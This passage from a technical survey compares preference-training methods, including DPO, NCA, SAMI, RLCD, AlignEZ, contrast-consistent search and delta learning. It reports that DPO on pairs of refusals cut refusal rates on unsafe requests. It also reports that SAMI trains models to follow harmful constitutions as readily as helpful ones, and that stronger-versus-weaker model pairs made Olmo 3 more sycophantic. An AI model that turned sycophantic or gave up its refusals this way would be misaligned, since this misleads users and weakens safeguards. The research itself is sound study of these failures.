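where aₜ is the action at step t, zₜ is the situation at that step, α is a scaling constant and γ gives less weight to later steps. With two sequences, the result is a contrastive loss, and with a ranking of several it is InfoNCE. On simulated robot manipulation tasks, the method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With denser preference data, it did better on five of six tasks.

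*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) interprets DPO through the InfoNCE bound on mutual information. The paired items are a reply and its label, preferred or rejected. Raters supply the labels, so the model learns information about their judgments. A label with two values can carry at most one bit, far less than a caption can reveal about a photograph.

The derivation by Xiao and colleagues is loose in its choice of negatives. A negative in InfoNCE should be a mismatched pair, such as a rejected reply with the label "preferred", but they use a rejected reply with its correct label. This doesn't affect the final formula, because the score they choose ignores the label.

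### Is RLHF itself contrastive learning?

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that all of RLHF is a form of contrastive learning. *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*, a poster at ICML 2026, has a nearly identical abstract and proposes a method with the same name, so it is evidently the same work under a new title.

Lv and colleagues imagine a "chosen" model that writes the preferred replies and a "rejection" model that writes the rejected ones. Training should increase the policy's mutual information with the chosen model and reduce it with the rejection model. They estimate this with a critic T, a function that scores replies. With one positive and one negative, the quantity to maximize becomes log σ(T⁺ − T⁻). If the critic is a reward model, this is the Bradley-Terry objective. This step is correct, but it follows from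 the identity between the two losses and doesn't require the imagined models.

The next step, from this formula to DPO, is much weaker. Lv and colleagues define the critic as log (π / π_chosen), which puts the chosen model in the denominator. The DPO formula has the reference model there. An appendix tries to justify the switch by assuming that the chosen model is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(αr) and rescaled. It then defines the reward through the policy, as DPO does, and obtains

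T = (1 − αβ) ( log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + log Z(x) )

The critic appears to be proportional to DPO's score, but the first factor is zero when α = 1/β, the value that makes the chosen model the RLHF optimum. The policy and the chosen model are then identical by definition, so the logarithm of their ratio is log 1, or zero, and every reply gets the same score. If α is larger than 1/β, the factor is negative and training would favour the rejected reply.

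The reinforcement learning stage fits the account even less well. Lv and colleagues reach its objective by "applying certain approximations", one of which moves a logarithm inside an average. This is accurate only if the policy and the chosen model give replies similar probabilities. The resulting penalty is for moving away from the chosen model rather than from the reference model, as in RLHF. The reward term also averages over the chosen model's replies, whereas RLHF averages over the policy's own replies. Lv and colleagues use the approximation error to explain why PPO clips its updates, but PPO's clipping compares the new policy with the one that generated the current batch, not with the reference model.

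They also conclude that RLHF can't give a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks. They define a model's "capacity" to answer a question as giving the correct answer a nonzero probability. But a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a language model gives every finite string a positive probability. By this definition, every language model already has the capacity to answer every question, so the conclusion rules out nothing.

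The version submitted to ICLR 2026, also called *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, acknowledges this objection and replaces the argument. It shows that the training signal for a reply is proportional to the reply's probability. This claim is more useful, and it fits policy gradients, which are computed only from replies that the policy generates. But it doesn't apply to the preferred replies in DPO, which come from the dataset. Training uses them however rarely the policy would generate them, and a rare reply starts with the same weight, β/2, as a common one.

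The link is therefore exact for reward modelling and DPO. For the reinforcement learning stage, Lv and colleagues offer an analogy and an approximation, and neither accounts for the fact that the policy learns from its own replies.

### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and this can happen while both become less likely. Suppose the example policy learns from one comparison, in which the useful reply beats the rude one. Training could lower the useful reply's probability from 0.1 to 0.05 and the rude reply's from 0.6 to 0.05. At β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15. But "It depends" now has a probability of 0.9, although the comparison provided no information about it.

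Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and reproduced it in a very simple setting. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred and rejected replies were one token each. These are some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

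| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last case is harmless because the probability went to replies with the same meaning. In the others, some of it went to the opposite answer.

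This can happen because the language modelling head scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the model's internal state. Suppose the vectors are (2, −1) for "No", (2, −2) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", and the state is (1, 0). All three tokens score 2, so each has a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors, which is (0, 1). One full step takes the state to (1, 1) and the scores to 1 for "No", 0 for "Never" and 3 for "Yes". "No" now beats "Never", but its probability has fallen to 0.11 and that of "Yes" has risen to 0.84. The subtraction cancels what the vectors for "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining direction aligns best with the vector for "Yes".

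For longer replies, the internal states at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues add up the states over each reply, giving H⁺ for the preferred reply and H⁻ for the rejected one, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means that the model represents the two replies more similarly. The theory behind the score makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each internal state freely, so the score needed testing on real models. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, by score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred replies gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more probability as scores increased. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other nor the similarity of their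 final internal states predicted these drops in probability.

This can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. Since the models already refused most requests, both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After training, the refusal rate on the same requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As in the "No" and "Never" example, training a model to prefer one refusal over another had made it more likely to give the opposite answer.

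Lv et al. and Xiao et al. emphasize an imbalance in the gradient more. As the rejected reply becomes unlikely, a small change in its probability affects the loss much more than the same change in the preferred reply's probability. Yet Rafailov et al.'s formula gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, so the imbalance depends partly on whether changes are measured in probability or log-probability. Both groups add that the two replies often share tokens, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. This is close to Razin et al.'s explanation, although their one-token experiments show that this can happen even when the replies have no token in common.

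### Proposed repairs

Filtering the data was the most effective repair in the refusal experiment. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but the rate fell when they kept more. Adding ordinary next-token training on the preferred replies to the DPO loss also prevented the fall, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

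Chen and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their second method, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), asks of each reply on its own whether it came from the optimal policy or from the reference model. For a preference pair, its loss is

L = −log σ(s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_l)

where s is DPO's score. The first term makes the preferred reply more likely, the second keeps it from rising without limit, and the third makes the rejected reply less likely. The first two balance when s_w = log 2. At β = 1, the preferred reply is then twice as likely as under the reference model, so a solution that lowers it no longer looks good.

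Chen and colleagues trained two models on preference pairs made for reasoning tasks. The larger, Mixtral 8×7B, averaged 56.3 across eight tests before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. Much of its gain with NCA came from two sets of simple word problems, where its scores rose by almost 40 points. They suggest that NCA suits mathematics and code, where the preferred reply is often simply correct, while DPO may suit open-ended tasks with no single right answer.

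Lv and colleagues propose mutual information optimization (MIO), which replaces DPO's estimate of mutual information with a more stable one. MIO's loss for a pair has the same formula as NCA's, but they tested the two as separate methods, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with UltraFeedback. MIO averaged 25.3 across eight mathematics and reasoning tests, DPO 23.8 and NCA 23.4. Since MIO and NCA have the same formula, the gap between them must come from training settings, such as the value of β, or from chance. MIO came first on five of the eight tests, but by only 0.02 to 0.14 points. NCA's large advantage over DPO disappeared here, perhaps because the training data were general chat instead of worked reasoning.

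InfoPO's loss, −log π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x), combines next-token training on the preferred reply with a push against the rejected one that weakens as that reply becomes less likely. When the rejected reply is a tenth as likely as it was, the push on its log-probability is a tenth as strong. Under DPO with β = 0.1 and no change in the preferred reply, the push would keep 89% of its original strength. Xiao and colleagues show that, on a Mistral model, preferred replies lost less probability under InfoPO than under DPO, while the gap between preferred and rejected replies still grew substantially.

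### Fresh replies and fixed pairs

RLHF guards against likelihood displacement because the policy keeps generating new replies during training. In the example where "It depends" rose to 0.9, that reply would make up most of the next batch, and the reward model would score it below the useful reply. The policy would then learn to prefer the useful reply whenever both appeared. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a reply outside the set can become common without ever being scored. Lv and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO can make a model more likely to generate replies unlike any in its training data.

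The source of the fixed pairs also matters. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using replies sampled from the reference model. If a public dataset contains replies from other models, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred ones, to reduce the mismatch between those replies and the ones the model would write itself.

The refusal experiment shows that a model's own replies aren't always better training data. Training the model with DPO on pairs of its own replies reduced refusals, while training it on replies from a varied set of other models, labelled by human raters, did not. The model's own replies were often too similar to each other, and the other set had clearer contrasts. But Razin and colleagues collected the model's replies only once, before training, so their result isn't evidence against sampling throughout training. In Christiano and colleagues' work on Pong, comparisons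 collected only at the start led to endless rallies, which favours continued sampling, though that work involved a reward model and a game.

### Preference training for CLIP

The link also works in the other direction. Researchers applied preference optimization to CLIP-type models in work presented at ICLR 2025. For a photograph x and a list of captions, CLIP's softmax gives each caption a probability, so we can treat CLIP as a policy that chooses from the list. If we put these probabilities into the DPO loss, the softmax totals cancel, just as Z(x) did. The difference between the two scores becomes

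(β/τ) [ ( c_w − c_l ) − ( c_w,ref − c_l,ref ) ]

where c_w and c_l are the photograph's cosines with the preferred and rejected captions, and "ref" marks those of the original CLIP. The loss therefore rewards the encoder for increasing the preferred caption's lead over what it was before training.

Suppose a photograph shows an apple with a paper label that reads "iPod". CLIP gives it a cosine of 0.25 with "an apple" and 0.30 with "an iPod" (invented numbers). With τ = 0.01, CLIP assigns "an apple" a probability below 1%. A rater then marks "an apple" as the better caption, and training on that judgment changes the cosines to 0.31 and 0.29, which raises the probability of "an apple" to 88%. The encoder can still only choose from the captions on the list.

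Methods that share a loss function can therefore still differ in the source of the verdict and the type of output, which are separate choices. The table compares the three procedures in their usual forms. DPO differs from the RLHF column mainly in using fixed pairs of replies and no separate reward model.

| | Contrastive pretraining | Unsupervised embedding alignment | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Place related items close together | Make corresponding items in two spaces coincide | Make the replies that people prefer more likely |
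| Data | Pairs of items, such as photographs and captions | Two sets of embeddings with no known pairs | Prompts, replies from the model and comparisons between replies |
| Source of the verdict | Whatever put the two items together, such as a web page or an annotator | The shapes of the two spaces | Human raters, or a model that stands in for them |
| What gets a score | The match between two items | A possible map or matching between the spaces | A reply to a prompt |
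| What training changes | The encoder's weights | The map | The reward model's weights, then the policy's |
| What comes out | An encoder that turns items into vectors | A map between two unchanged encoders | A language model that writes different replies |

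## How far contrastive methods get without preference labels

Several methods make a language model more helpful or less harmful without anyone comparing its replies. They are the best counterexamples to the claim that a model needs preference labels. In all of them, people still indicate what they want by writing a principle, wording a prompt or choosing which models to learn from.

### Matching replies to written principles

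SAMI, which Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, applies the InfoNCE loss to a language model's own replies. It assumes that a base model already has a weak connection between a written principle and the behaviour that would follow it. Training strengthens that connection in four steps:

1. A language model writes some principles and the opposite of each one. The program combines them into short sets of instructions, or constitutions.
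2. For each prompt, the program picks two constitutions, and the model being trained writes one reply under each.
3. The program computes the log-probability of every reply under every constitution.
4. Training changes the weights so that each reply fits its own constitution better than the other one.

Suppose the constitutions are "Be polite" and "Be rude". The model answers the meeting prompt with the useful reply under the first and the rude reply under the second. The log-probabilities might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

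| | Useful reply | Rude reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Be polite" | −20 | −22 |
| "Be rude" | −21 | −21 |

The true pairs are on the diagonal, as in CLIP's similarity matrix, and the loss again covers both rows and columns:

L = −(1/2C) Σⱼ ( log [ π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / Σₖ π(yₖ | x, cⱼ) ] + log [ π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / Σₖ π(yⱼ | x, cₖ) ] )

C is the number of constitutions, and yⱼ is the reply the model wrote under constitution cⱼ. The first term compares the replies under one constitution, and the second compares the constitutions for one reply. In the example, the true pairs get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50 in the rows and 0.73 in both columns, so the loss is 0.36. Training moves these probabilities toward 1 and the others toward 0, so the matrix approaches the identity matrix. As with DPO, the scores come from the model's own probabilities, so training changes what the model writes.

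Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and discarded the preference labels. After three rounds, its replies beat the base model's 66% of the time on the helpfulness prompts and 77% of the time on the harmlessness prompts. They also beat those of Mistral's instruction-tuned version 54% and 57% of the time, respectively. Each round retrains the base model on replies from the latest version, and the last round makes only six weight updates on 768 examples. A model can't learn much that is new in six updates, so this supports the assumption that the base model already connected principles with behaviour.

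The comparison with the instruction-tuned model is weaker evidence than it looks. Each win rate comes from 250 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three points, so 54% isn't clearly better than an even split. On summarizing Reddit posts, Mistral 7B with the same kind of training won only 44% or 47% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, depending on which model wrote the principles. GPT-4 judged all the comparisons and was told to pick the reply that better fitted the constitution, not the one a user would find more useful.

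Some human feedback may also have reached SAMI indirectly. Claude Opus wrote the principles for the dialogue experiment, and the instruction-tuned Mistral wrote those for one version of the summarizing experiment. Both models had already gone through post-training. The researchers also shortened Claude's principles by hand and removed replies that began with "I'm sorry", to keep the model being trained from learning to be evasive.

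Too much training makes the model produce gibberish. This can happen because, as with DPO, the loss can fall while each reply becomes less likely under its own constitution. Fränken and colleagues limited the problem by making few updates, since a KL penalty hadn't helped in early tests.

### Obeying a principle and its opposite

SAMI's loss doesn't favour "Be polite" over "Be rude". Swapping the order of the two constitutions reorders both the rows and the columns of the matrix, but the true pairs stay on the diagonal and the loss stays the same. Training therefore makes the model follow either instruction more closely, so it becomes ruder when prompted to be rude.

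The dialogue experiment used four constitutions, each combining "helpful" or "not helpful" with "harmless" or "not harmless". One told the model to give vague answers, and another told it to answer every request directly and disregard ethics and the law. Training treated all four as equally good targets. The preference came from Fränken and colleagues, who put the helpful and harmless constitution in the prompt when they measured win rates. They acknowledge that their approach could help train models to follow harmful principles.

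If raters reversed every verdict, SAMI with the same constitutions would still produce the same model, because it doesn't use preference labels. People with the reversed preferences could get the replies they like by putting the opposite constitution in the prompt. RLHF would produce a different model, one that writes rude replies without being told to.

A model can also learn to follow principles it never saw in training. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on 15 principles for summaries, including "talk like a pirate", along with their opposites. The trained model beat the base model 60% of the time on these principles and 63% of the time on five new ones. When it first wrote out how it would apply the principles, it won 68% and 67% of the time.

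A reply can follow the constitution without being useful to the user, and the loss favours replies that reveal which constitution produced them, whether or not they help. This may be why the trained Mistral, when a user asked for pranks to play with a pen, began by citing "the constitution", which the user had not mentioned.

Govande (2024), in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, more directly separated principle-following from general reply quality. He used SAMI to train Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts from eight datasets, with principles such as "think step by step" and their opposites. When GPT-4 judged how well replies followed the stated principles, the SAMI model beat a DPO model 57.5% of the time and an instruction-tuned one 58% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the replies without any principles, all three models won between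 49% and 51% of their comparisons. We would expect this if SAMI teaches a model to follow stated principles but not to write replies that are preferred in general.

Govande first tried training on replies written by the base model itself, as Fränken and colleagues had done, but these gave too little signal. He used replies from the instruction-tuned Llama instead, so his model learned partly from that model's earlier post-training. SAMI also raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics by only 1.1 points, while ordinary next-token training on the step-by-step solutions raised it by 3.2 points.

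*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) replaces the written constitution with a numerical preference vector. It pairs each reply with the vector the model received when writing it, and uses other vectors as negatives. The InfoNCE loss then trains the model to write replies that match the vector. As with SAMI, someone has to specify what they want before the model can write it, in this case by choosing the vector.

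### Labels from opposed prompts

A principle can also supply the labels for ordinary RLHF. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a base model two versions of each prompt, one asking for a harmless reply and one asking for a harmful reply. They automatically labelled the reply to the first as better. The rest of the training was standard RLHF with PPO.

For the meeting prompt, we could ask for a polite answer and a rude one, and label the polite one as better without reading either. The two prompts should differ in as few words as possible. If the polite prompt were also longer and more formal, the reward model might learn to favour formality.

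The usual alternative is to sample two replies to the same prompt and have a language model judge which is better. The replies are often so similar that the judgment is mostly noise. In one example, both replies helped a user damage someone's reputation, but the judge gave one a 58% chance of being better. Replies generated from opposed prompts differ more clearly.

Yang and colleagues had people compare the resulting models, all based on LLaMA 7B. The two scores in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. On helpfulness, RLCD beat training on a model's verdicts by 5.88 to 3.12 when a 7-billion-parameter model produced the preference data, but only by 4.51 to 4.49 when a 30-billion-parameter model did. The larger model was probably a good enough judge that opposed prompts no longer had an advantage. RLCD still beat next-token training on the positive replies alone by 5.72 to 3.28, so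 the contrast with bad replies was useful.

The researchers put their own judgement into the wording of the prompts. They wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, one pair for helpfulness and three for story outlines, and used each set with about 40,000 prompts. Swapping "harmless" and "harmful" would have trained the opposite behaviour.

The automatic label is sometimes wrong, since a model may misunderstand the prompt or happen to write a good reply to the negative version. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) therefore adds a second step, in which the model scores its own replies using a pair of opposed prompts. The model then trains on the reply pairs with a method based on DPO instead of PPO.

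### Editing the model's internal states

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, use opposed prompts without changing the weights at all. Their method, AlignEZ, has a base model describe a helpful agent and a harmful agent for each prompt, then reply as each of them. The program subtracts the internal state for the harmful reply from the state for the helpful one. A singular value decomposition of these differences gives a set of directions θ. When the model answers a new prompt, the program edits its state h in five layers:

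- To suppress a direction, it replaces h with h − max(0, h · θ) θ.
- To amplify a direction, it replaces h with h + tanh(h · θ) θ.

With h = (3, 1) and θ = (1, 0), suppression gives (0, 1) and amplification gives about (4, 1). These edits can change what the model writes.

Adila and colleagues tested AlignEZ on four base models and four kinds of task. GPT-4 judged the edited model's replies better more often than worse in 14 of the 16 combinations, with an average lead of 7.2 percentage points. Contrastive activation addition, a similar method that used human-labelled pairs, had about the same average lead (7.4 points) but was less consistent, coming out ahead in only nine combinations.

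The pairs are noisy. For two of the models, a separate reward model scored the "helpful" reply higher in only 56% to 72% of pairs. Generating more pairs didn't solve the problem, because their quality and variety declined.

The decomposition also finds only a line, without indicating which end is helpful. Swapping all the helpful and harmful replies would reverse every difference but leave the same lines. AlignEZ selects directions by comparing them with the model's state for the prompt, and the researchers decide for each kind of task whether to amplify or suppress them. Their prompts determine which contrast the method looks for, but the choice to amplify or suppress a direction doesn't come from the pairs, which makes it harder to know why the edits help.

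### Searching for truth

Contrast-consistent search, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), also looks for a direction in a model's internal states, but the aim is to tell true answers from false ones. The program gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". It removes the general difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts, then trains a small classifier to turn each state into a probability that the answer is true. The loss for one question is

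L = [ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ is the probability for "No". The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the classifier from giving both answers 0.5.

For the question "Does the Danube end in the Black Sea?", probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" give a loss of 0.01. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss, so the classifier might label every true answer false. A few questions with known answers would be enough to correct this.

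More seriously, the direction may have nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy the loss equally well. Suppose a classifier gives "Yes" a probability of 1 if the question mentions a river and 0 otherwise, and gives "No" the opposite probability. Its loss is zero, but it contains no information about which answers are true. The paper's experiments show that the method does pick up prominent features other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such features by adding a clustering step before the search, which helps only if truth is the most prominent feature that remains.

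Even a reliable truth detector would not rank the replies to the meeting prompt, since advice can be rude without being false. The search also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so by itself it does not change what the model writes.

### Preferring a stronger model to a weaker one

Preference pairs don't need a judge if we already know which of two models is better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested always treating the larger model's reply as the preferred one, the rule behind half of Olmo 3's chat pairs. They used DPO to train the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters to prefer replies from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Across 11 benchmarks, the resulting model matched the finished Tülu 3, whose developers had used models of about 70 billion parameters to write replies and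 about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments to rank them.

Neither Qwen model was better than the model that learned from them. A model can learn from weaker ones because comparing them can cancel the faults they share. Suppose good behaviour lies in the direction (1, 0), and the two weak models pull toward (−0.1, 1) and (−0.4, 1). Imitating either would be a mistake, but subtracting the second from the first gives (0.3, 0), which points the right way. Geng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network.

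They also tested the idea on a feature that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in a reply by Llama 3.2 3B:

| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate replies with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer replies with 3 sections to replies with 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer replies with 2 sections to replies with 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one reply with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

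The two rows with opposite preferences are a real example of the reversed-verdict argument. Both use the same replies, but the model writes many more headings or almost none depending on which reply is preferred. The figure of 81 also shows that a preference for "more" sets no limit, since the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

Which reply is preferred also affects general ability, though much less. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own replies to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model raised its average over eight benchmarks by 0.4 points. Training it with the preference reversed lowered the average by 0.7 points.

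Delta learning therefore replaces judgements about individual pairs with a single judgement about which model is better. That judgement may be wrong for a particular pair, and it applies to every difference between the two models. Blank and colleagues showed this risk when they found that pairs of this kind made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. The Qwen models and the model that learned from them were also already instruction-tuned, so the method depends on earlier training to teach models how to answer.

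Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, use a related contrast to write better training examples. Their method, CoDIT, compares a post-trained model with its own base model and scores each possible next token by

log π_post(token) − log π_base(token)

This is DPO's score for a single token when β = 1, the policy is the post-trained model, and the reference is the base model. If the post-trained model gives "Thank" a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A nonsensical token could score higher if its probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, so CoDIT considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the post-trained model. It chooses the highest-scoring one and repeats until the reply is complete.

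Ichinose and colleagues used CoDIT to generate replies to about 250,000 instructions, then instruction-tuned other base models on them. In all nine model combinations, CoDIT's replies made better training data than ordinary replies from the same post-trained model, based on scores on the chat benchmark WildBench and plain win rates on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, CoDIT came first in only four of the nine. A judge model rated the two kinds of reply about equally good, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from better individual replies. CoDIT needs no new preference labels, but it only amplifies what the model learned in earlier post-training, including any preferences learned from people.

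### Letting a model label its own data

The strongest result without new labels doesn't use a contrastive loss. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an Anthropic project of 2025, had pretrained models label their own training data. Their algorithm searches for labels that maximize

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example, such as a pair of replies, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the pretrained model gives that label. The total is high if each label is easy to predict from the others, which favours labels that follow a single idea. A second term penalizes contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and B better than A. The program can't check every set of labels, so it relabels one example at a time and decides whether to keep each change based on its effect on the total.

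Llama 3 models trained on these labels did as well as those trained on the datasets' own labels, and better than those trained on crowdworkers' labels. The tests covered common misconceptions, checking mathematical answers and judging helpfulness. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model this way from the data behind a commercial Claude model, and used it in reinforcement learning to turn a pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku into an assistant. The reward model was more accurate than one trained on human labels. The resulting assistant scored higher than one trained with human supervision, but the scores came from a preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they measure agreement with another trained model, not with users.

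The direction probably comes from the pretraining text. A model trained on many discussions of good and bad answers can predict which answer people would call more helpful. The algorithm's labels would therefore stay the same if raters reversed all their judgments.

Wen and colleagues describe a milder case of this problem. If someone prefers poems about the sun, the algorithm can't discover that preference and does no better than chance, because it finds only ideas already prominent in the pretrained model. They add that people still need to supply a task description or a constitution, because the algorithm gives them limited control over the model's behavior.

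The table compares the sources of human judgement in these methods.

| Method | What it contrasts | Where human judgement enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMI | Replies under different constitutions | The constitution in the prompt | Wins 66% and 77% against the base model, but about 50% in Govande's test without stated principles |
| RLCD | Replies to opposed prompts | The wording of the prompts | Beats a model's verdicts at 7 billion parameters and ties on helpfulness at 30 billion |
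| AlignEZ | Internal states for "helpful" and "harmful" replies | The prompts, and the choice to amplify or suppress | Average lead of 7.2 points over base models |
| Contrast-consistent search | "Yes" and "No" answers to one question | The choice of questions, and a check of which end means "true" | Finds a consistent direction, which may not be truth |
| Delta learning | Replies from a stronger and a weaker model | The judgement that one model is better, and both models' earlier training | Matches Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks |
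| CoDIT | A post-trained model and its base model | The earlier post-training | Better instruction-tuning data in all nine combinations on two chat benchmarks |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Nothing (it looks for labels that predict each other) | Text written by people, and a task description or constitution | Matches training on the datasets' own labels in three tests |
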